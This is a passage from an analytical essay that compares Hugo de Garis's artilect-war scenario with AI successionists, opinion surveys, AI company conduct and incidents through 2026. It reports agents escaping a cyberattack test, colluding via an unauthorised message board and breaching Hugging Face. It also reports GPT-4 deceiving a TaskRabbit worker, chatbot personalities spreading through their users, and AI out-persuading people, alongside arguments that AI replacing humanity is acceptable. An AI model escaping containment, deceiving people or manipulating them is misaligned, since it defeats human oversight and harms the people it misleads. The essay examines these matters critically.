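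Nick Land, a British philosopher, used de Garis's scenario. On his blog *Xenosystems* in the 2010s, he found it plausible that conflict over machine intelligence would overshadow every other political dispute. But he had reached his own position much earlier. In *Meltdown* (1994), he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" and described capitalism and technology as a single process that was escaping human control. Nobody chooses this process in Land's account, so it doesn't depend on anyone adopting Cosmism. His work is therefore better evidence that he read de Garis than that de Garis converted him.

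### The successionists

AI successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, became much more visible after 2022. Its main advocates don't base their arguments on de Garis. Several of them, like de Garis, drew on Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and heirs a year before de Garis published the word "artilect". A resemblance between de Garis and a writer of the 2020s may therefore come from Moravec, or from the two reaching the same idea independently.

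Richard Sutton is the most eminent of them. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to develop reinforcement learning, the method of training a machine through rewards. When he presented his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he wrote that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". In the talk, he quotes Moravec and asks why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient.

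In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that no single authority runs the world and could enforce an agreement about AI, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Whitby had denied the last step in 2000, and Sutton doesn't give enough support for it. Even if every step is right, Sutton still needs a further argument that people should welcome succession. He suggests that they can take pride in AIs by choosing to regard them as their children, whose achievements would also be humanity's.

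But proud parents usually expect to be on good terms with their children. A parent whose child planned to kill the whole family would have reason to be afraid, however gifted the child was.

Daniel Faggella, an American writer and founder of an AI market research firm, sets more conditions before he would hand the future over to machines. In *A Worthy Successor* (2023), he defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He considers creating one the ultimate moral aim of AGI. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers and new forms of value. He compares humanity to a torch and life to its flame, and considers the flame more important.

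Faggella's standard fills the largest gap in de Garis's argument, which neglects whether an artilect would feel anything. He also wants governments to cooperate so that companies racing each other don't build something unworthy. His standard is hard to apply because there is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, and a machine trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. His definition also depends on what "you" would prefer, but two people might disagree about the same machine, and they couldn't both have the future they want.

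The effective accelerationists (e/acc) began as mostly anonymous Twitter accounts in 2022. Their best-known founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a physicist who posted as Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he and a co-author argue that the laws of thermodynamics favour forms of life that capture and use more energy, and that people should go along with this "will of the universe". They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Other e/acc texts deny any wish to get rid of people and call human flourishing a core value, so the movement has no single position on extinction.

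The appeal to thermodynamics has the same fault as de Garis's ladder of evolution. A forest fire releases energy faster than the forest would have, but nobody thinks this makes it an improvement. A person needs a standard of value from outside physics to distinguish a flourishing civilisation from a fire.

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, gives a more careful argument for a more extreme conclusion. Shiller starts from the claim that people have strong moral reasons to give future generations a much better world if this requires comparatively little sacrifice. He argues that if engineers could create artificial beings with much better lives than humans have, the next generations should be artificial, and humanity should arrange its own extinction to free the Earth's resources for them. He has in mind a planned ending, not a massacre. His argument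 depends on treating the absence of future humans as a small loss to people alive now, which many would dispute, since parents care whether they will have grandchildren.

The table compares these positions with de Garis's on the points that matter most for Cosmism.

| Holder | Is human extinction acceptable? | Is there a duty to build? | Must the successor meet a standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis | Yes as a risk, and he ranks it below never building artilects | He speaks of destiny and leaves people free to refuse | Only godlike capacity |
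| Goertzel | It is no part of his plan, since people may stay human | No, but he hopes that people will build | Joy, growth and choice should increase |
| Sutton | People shouldn't fear being succeeded | He thinks it inevitable and says people should embrace it | No test, though he hopes for good values |
| Faggella | Yes, if the successor is worthy | He calls it the ultimate aim of AGI | Yes, including consciousness |
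| Verdon | He has no special attachment to biological life | People should follow the universe's tendency | No, competition decides |
| Shiller | Yes, as a planned outcome | Yes, given his assumptions | Yes, much better lives |

De Garis's distinctive contribution is the gamble of building godlike machines before anyone knows how they will behave. Shiller and Faggella ask instead whether people should make way for beings known to be better. A person can therefore be a successionist and reject Cosmism. Faggella would have to oppose building an artilect that might be unconscious, even if it were certain to be a trillion trillion times more capable than a person. Goertzel, conversely, would take the risk but doesn't want humanity replaced.

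De Garis is also unusual in expecting a war. He assumed that billions of people would oppose building godlike machines and thought they would have good reasons, whereas Sutton writes as if people only need to adjust their feelings.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a well-known text of 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen supports AI for what it can do for people, a benefit de Garis never claimed for the artilect. The text is easily mistaken for successionism because Andreessen writes that letting people die by preventing an AI that could have saved them is "a form of murder". This resembles de Garis's charge of deicide, but the victims Andreessen means are human beings who might have lived.

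### Recent critics

In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes the disappearance of our species from its disappearance without any successors. Most people would consider both terrible. A successionist regards only the second as a catastrophe, and may not notice that the word "humanity" has come to include machines. But de Garis wrote plainly that his artilects might exterminate the human species, and he didn't call them human to soften it.

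Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares challenge successionism on its own terms. They lead the former Singularity Institute, which de Garis had mocked for its faith in friendly machines, and by 2025 they had become as pessimistic as his Terrans. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers using present methods do not choose the motives a machine develops, so a superhuman AI would pursue strange goals that have little to do with anything people value. If they are right, Faggella and Goertzel would probably not welcome such a successor. The argument is weaker against de Garis, who values artilects for their capacity and would presumably value even a very strange one.

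In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, asks why the idea is spreading. He starts from the discomfort of people who work on AI, or admire it, and also believe that it might end humanity. It is painful to think that your work may kill your children, and people are more likely to remember and pass on an idea that relieves this pain. Successionism relieves it well because it presents the feared outcome as inevitable, deserved or even heroic, so builders can keep their jobs without feeling guilty. On this account nobody has to design the ideology, since people will keep the versions that comfort them and forget the others.

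This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show whether successionism is true. Comforting beliefs can be correct, and a Terran's belief that people are irreplaceable is comforting too. Kulveit's argument is a reason for suspicion, particularly when someone with a career in AI finds the case for replacement unusually persuasive.

De Garis only partly fits the pattern. He was a brain builder who feared the results of his work and came to see it as a sacred mission, much as Kulveit would predict. But he published the main ideas before he had built anything to feel guilty about. If Cosmism was supposed to comfort him, it worked poorly, because he kept having the nightmares.

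## How the scenario compares with people and events since

The successionists who write books and give interviews are a tiny group, so their views are poor evidence of how many people would become Cosmists. De Garis tried to find out by asking his audiences to vote. He says in the 2001 manuscript that he had expected about 10 per cent to side with the Cosmists, but the votes split around 50/50, with some audiences 60/40 in favour of building artilects and others 60/40 against.

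### The votes at his lectures

According to the 2008 paper, de Garis asked his listeners at the end of a talk whether they personally felt that humanity should build artilects, "despite the risk that they might decide, in a highly advanced form," to wipe people out. They could answer only yes or no, even if they wanted to wait a century or build something less powerful.

People who go to a lecture on godlike machines are probably more interested in them than most. The audience voted just after hearing de Garis, who dreamed of building such machines, describe what they could do. He gave no figure for the risk of extinction, so listeners may have imagined anything from one in a million to one in two. He also published no vote counts, dates or audience sizes.

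The differences between de Garis's audiences may be due to chance. If half of all potential attendees favoured building artilects, a random audience of 100 would cast between 40 and 60 yes votes about 95 per cent of the time, which is the whole range he reports.

Answers to questions about extinction also depend heavily on what people have just heard. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked British adults to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80 per cent to everyone was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent. When the researchers added that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long and wonderful future, about three quarters thought the step to extinction was worse. De Garis told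 his listeners about the wonderful future that artilects might have, and their vote might have been different if he had spent as long on humanity's.

De Garis explained the even split by saying that most people are torn. He found his listeners, like himself, "highly ambivalent", awed by what artilects could become and horrified by the prospect of a war that would kill billions. This seems right, but it weakens his conclusion that the split will make the war more bitter. A yes-or-no vote can split evenly whether the voters are all torn and lean slightly one way or the other, or belong to two groups who hate each other. Only the hostile groups are close to war, since people who are torn may welcome a compromise.

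De Garis expected fear to turn most people into Terrans once the machines became threatening, so he did not treat the votes as a forecast either. He thought even some Cosmists might change sides after seeing how Cyborgs behaved. His estimates of the two camps' sizes vary within the manuscript. He says the Terrans could not win quickly by killing a few million Cosmists, because both camps will become aware of the issue in roughly equal numbers. A few pages later, he describes the Cosmists as outcasts among a "vast Terran majority". He may have had two stages of the conflict in mind, though he doesn't say so.

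De Garis's secret colony would need only several hundred people, fewer than one in ten million of the world's population, so no survey could detect it or rule it out. Surveys are more useful for judging how much public support the Cosmists would have before they had to hide.

### What the public and researchers say

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Some 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI at all, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted developers to build it as quickly as possible.

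Many of the 64 per cent would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe, so they are not Terrans. De Garis thought such proof was impossible, and anyone who agreed with him but still demanded it would have to oppose artilects permanently. Some of the 5 per cent probably expect the machines to be safe, so they are not necessarily Cosmists. Even so, 5 per cent is closer to his first guess of 10 per cent than to the votes at his lectures.

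A British poll gave a similar result. YouGov questioned 2,344 adults in January 2025 for Control AI, another group that campaigns for limits on AI, and *Time* reported that 60 per cent favoured outlawing AI "smarter" than humans. Both sponsors wanted people to be worried, so the exact percentages should be treated with care, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 64 to 5.

Researchers are more willing to continue. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). About 70 per cent opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence until there was a way to control it fully, and 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Someone who thinks the danger is far away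 can oppose a halt without sharing the Cosmists' willingness to risk extinction. When asked about priorities, 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing general intelligence directly.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Many of these researchers continue to work on AI, so in one sense they accept the risk. But Grace and her colleagues asked how likely the catastrophe was, not whether anything could be worth it. A researcher might carry on because the benefits to people seem large, because stopping alone would change nothing, or because the work is interesting.

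None of these surveys included de Garis's question. They left out the godlike machine that is supposed to make the risk worthwhile, and they had no question about whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Together, they suggest that most people want limits on AI and that researchers are more willing to keep developing it, but they do not show that many researchers would sacrifice humanity to build an artilect.

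### The debate and the company leaders

De Garis expected intellectuals to be arguing vigorously about artilects between 2000 and 2010. If progress was slow, he thought, they would run out of things to say and wait, while journalists kept the subject in public view. He expected the argument to spread later to priests, politicians and the general public. Apart from the dates, this is a good description of what happened. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two years later the newly elected Pope Leo XIV told his cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security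 Council on the danger.

De Garis was less successful in predicting what the argument would be about. Most of the disagreement is over how large the danger is and whether engineers can control it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, for example, called for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. Its signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. Many people now take the Terran side, but their opponents mostly reply that AI will be good for people or that the danger is exaggerated. Hardly any take the Cosmist position that superintelligence would be worth dying for.

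De Garis expected the heads of AI companies to become powerful Cosmists while hiding how intelligent their machines could become. Instead, they advertise the prospect of superintelligence and talk openly about catastrophe. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", and his company went on building more capable models.

An executive who says this and continues seems to fit half of de Garis's definition, because he knowingly accepts a risk to everyone. But the usual reasons for accepting it differ from de Garis's. Amodei hopes that AI will cure diseases and end poverty, and he has argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have cautious companies at the front. Neither reason depends on the machine being valuable for its own sake. If AI were certain to kill everyone, neither would hold, but an artilect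 would still have the value de Garis gives it.

In September 2026 Amodei went further and called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, that Altman promised to match it, and that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* expressed the same concern. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he had delayed one of his models over safety.

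De Garis's scenario has no place for a leader who wants to build very intelligent machines slowly, because he thought people would either build artilects or not. A defender of the scenario could reply that a slowdown only postpones the choice. Company leaders also have reasons to say what a worried public wants to hear. Their actions are better evidence, but that evidence is mixed. According to the news site Semafor, Anthropic dropped a promise in February 2026 to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would not pause if a competitor was close behind. This is an example of the economic momentum de Garis described, and it occurred at a company whose founders were more worried about AI than most.

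De Garis's expectation that doubters would gradually leave the laboratories also has some support. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, told *Fortune* in 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working there on the long-term safety of AI had gone. In September 2026, NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. But people who leave one laboratory don't always leave the field. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because of safety worries, and built one of its strongest rivals. De Garis expected worried researchers to resign or turn to sabotage, but he did not foresee that they might speed up the race by trying to run it more responsibly.

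### Rivalry, accidents and violence

De Garis correctly predicted that the United States and China would become the main rivals in AI when China's economy was still small and most of its researchers were poor. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In his scenario, countries that ban artilects impose an embargo on those that refuse to do so. The United States has the opposite purpose, which is to stay ahead in AI.

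By September 2026 American politics also fit his argument about military momentum. The Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Yet in the same month he and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin regular talks, which Axios described as a "super intelligence" dialogue. Agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to stop AI development, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they set up a hotline. But de Garis thought that neither side could risk trusting the other, and a working incident channel would be slight evidence against him.

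His prediction that machines would eventually do something badly wrong has held up best. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. The agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for thousands of developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

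The breach is close to what de Garis called a "partial disaster", in which machines are intelligent enough to be threatening but not enough to escape human control altogether. It also came early, since he expected the climbing time, when the two camps would form, to start no earlier than 2030. If the breach marks the start of that period, it came before the molecular robots and detailed knowledge of the brain that he thought would come first.

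The reaction was milder than de Garis predicted. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and began releasing a new flagship model six days later. After another of its agents got round a restriction in September, it again stopped training its most capable models and later cancelled a release. OpenAI made these decisions about its own products itself, and the public did not force politicians to ban anything.

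The closest thing to a collective response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press and *Forbes*, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also sets no limit on how intelligent a machine may be, so it would offer Terrans almost nothing they want.

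De Garis could fairly reply that he never expected one accident to be enough, and that nobody died in the Hugging Face breach. But that reply makes this part of his scenario hard to test, because he could count a government ban on advanced AI as confirmation and explain the lack of one by saying the accidents have not yet been bad enough.

AI companies have faced threats and some violence, as de Garis predicted. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after an apparent threat from a man who had belonged to the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man and accused him of throwing a firebomb at Altman's house and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said the man was carrying a document that discussed human extinction and advocated killing AI executives.

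If the prosecutors are right, the attacker had the motive that de Garis gave his Terrans. But he seems to have acted alone, and campaigners for a pause in AI development condemned the attack. A few isolated attacks don't amount to the public panic de Garis described, and most political movements with millions of sympathisers attract somebody violent. The evidence for de Garis's scenario would be stronger if organised groups started to defend the violence or people who favoured AI started to arm themselves, but neither had happened by autumn 2026.

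### Machines that win people over

In every version of the artilect war, humans do the recruiting, because the machine they are fighting over has not been built yet. De Garis did recognize that an intelligent machine might get people to help it. When a correspondent suggested keeping artilects away from weapons, he replied that an artilect could get them by persuading people "through bribes, threats, inspiration". But he used the idea only to show that artilects would be hard to contain, and never included the people they persuaded as a force in his war.

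He also foresaw that people would grow fond of machines. He expected lonely people to buy conversational computers that would learn their owners' interests as well as a spouse does after years of marriage, and he thought many owners would come to prefer them to human company. But he discussed these "talkies" mainly to explain why the industry would be rich and why its products would eventually frighten people, and he didn't consider that an owner might take the machine's side.

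Machines can already persuade people very well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their subjects, researched beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, people talked to either an AI system or canvassers from a British fundraising firm and could then give real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers.

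The researchers traced the advantage to how much information the AI could supply quickly. When they limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. So the advantage did not depend on charm or mysterious insight into its listeners. That makes the result more worrying, since speed is easy to provide and one system can talk to millions of people at once.

Still, donating to a children's charity is very different from helping a machine against other people. The participants had agreed to take part and were talking by text, and the researchers had decided what the AI should argue for. Terrans could use the same system to win support for a ban. The experiments show that a machine could be excellent at recruiting people, but whoever or whatever sets its goals would determine whom it recruits and for what.

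Attachment may be as important as argument in leading people to side with machines. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced through long conversations that the company's language model LaMDA was a person. He said that it had asked him for a lawyer, and he invited one to his house to talk to it. Google rejected his claims and dismissed him. Lemoine believed that LaMDA could suffer, and he wanted to protect it and have Google ask for its consent before experimenting on it. He could want this without thinking that LaMDA was godlike or that anybody should risk extinction to build a better machine.

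A larger group formed in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with the more capable GPT-5. So many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. When it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, users protested again. Huiqian Lai examined 1,482 social media posts from the campaign in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026). Some of the users had relied on GPT-4o for their work, while others were grieving for a companion. These users wanted the less intelligent model back because they knew it, whereas a Cosmist should have welcomed its more intelligent replacement.

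Other people have come to revere their chatbots. *Rolling Stone* reported in May 2025 on people whose partners believed that ChatGPT was revealing cosmic secrets to them or had chosen them for a mission. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez collected public posts by users whose chatbots had taken on spiritual personalities. Some users published manifestos for AI rights that the chatbots had written, along with prompts meant to bring the same personality to life in other models. Lopez couldn't say how many people were involved, and some may have been playing a game. Even if the chatbots had no plan, a personality that leads its users to copy it will spread further than one that doesn't, by the same kind of selection that improved de Garis's walking stick legs.

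This reverence differs from the scientist's religion that de Garis had in mind. The closest anyone has come to founding such a religion is probably Way of the Future, a church devoted to a god based on AI. The engineer Anthony Levandowski described it to *Wired* in 2017, closed it a few years later, and said in 2023 that he was reviving it. His god had not yet been built, so believers had to be moved by an idea, whereas a chatbot answers its users at once, remembers their troubles and tells them that they matter.

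OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Almost all of them are presumably harmless, and someone who is upset at losing a chatbot may still refuse to do anything dangerous for it. But the group is several thousand times as large as the group of colonists in de Garis's plan, and its members became attached without being converted to an ideology.

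People who help a machine for money need no ideology either. When researchers tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it messaged a worker on the website TaskRabbit to ask for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 falsely replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker believed it and solved the puzzle. The researchers had set up the task and helped the model with parts of it, so this was not an escape attempt. But it shows that someone can help a machine for pay without knowing it is a machine or having any reason to think about the future of humanity.

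A helper therefore doesn't need to share any Cosmist beliefs. Someone who loves a particular chatbot may be indifferent to all others, someone working for pay may dislike AI, and someone who has been deceived may be a convinced Terran. Belief would matter more if the machine's aims were known and helping it was obviously dangerous, because affection and money might then not be enough. De Garis's Terrans look for their enemies among people with Cosmist opinions, so they could imprison every Cosmist and still miss a lonely man who has never heard of artilects but does a small favour for one that talks to him.
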